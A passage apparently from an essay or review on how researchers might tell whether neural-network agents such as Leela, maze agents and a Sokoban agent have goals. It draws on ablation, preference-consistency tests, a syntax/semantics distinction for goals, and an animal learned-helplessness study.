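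There is no comparable result for Leela, but researchers could use the ablation method from the arithmetic study. They could sort chess puzzles by pattern, find the components that matter most for one pattern, and remove them. Performance should then fall on all patterns if Leela uses one general procedure, but mainly on the chosen pattern if it uses separate rules. Cruz found that different attention heads matter for checkmates and for other puzzles, which is weak evidence for some specialisation.

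There is also a reply from behaviour. If an agent had only a jumble of unrelated responses, its choices between unfamiliar objects should often be inconsistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents, each trained to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and in most cases then retrained on another. They placed each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects and tried to summarise its choices with one score per object:

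P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this model predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the agents' more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training did not require such consistency.

Consistent scores are good evidence against a jumble, but not against a few simple attractions that add up, because an agent drawn strongly to crosses and weakly to red things would also produce them. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, which is compatible with that explanation.

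### The form of a goal and its content

A distinction that Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics helps keep these objections apart. The *syntax* of a goal is the form in which an agent represents it and how that form can combine with others. Its *semantics* is what the representation means, which in their main example is a ranking of possible ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking, so the meaning stays the same.

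Interpretability studies have mostly found internal representations that could serve more than one goal. For example, a grid of activations with a peak at the cheese would suit an agent that avoids cheese as well as one that seeks it. Which goal it serves depends only on the behaviours that the rest of the network favours in response. A network could also consistently favour winning without storing "win" in any separate place, in which case researchers would have no representation of that preference that they could easily edit.

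Another test is how a system combines goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can pursue a large cheese plus a small blue one, or the large cheese plus a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals first, it would find a route to all three. The Sokoban agent does something closer to combining goals when it redirects one of two boxes headed for the same target. Training never required the maze mouse to combine goals, because its episode ends when it reaches the cheese.

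Philosophers seem to have written little about reading goals from the inside of a network. Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism covers internal states as well as behaviour, but there seems to be no detailed exchange about the maze, chess or Sokoban evidence. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They define a network's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. A bag of heuristics could then have a goal, or several at once. This definition is useful for describing failures, but we cannot use it to determine whether the agent would change course if the goal lost its value.

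Schulz and Scheuber describe a case from animal research that suggests a better answer to the sceptic. Dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. Either they had learned that their actions were useless, or passivity was their default response to long shocks and having control suppressed it. For decades, both explanations fitted the observed behaviour. Researchers then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second explanation predicted.
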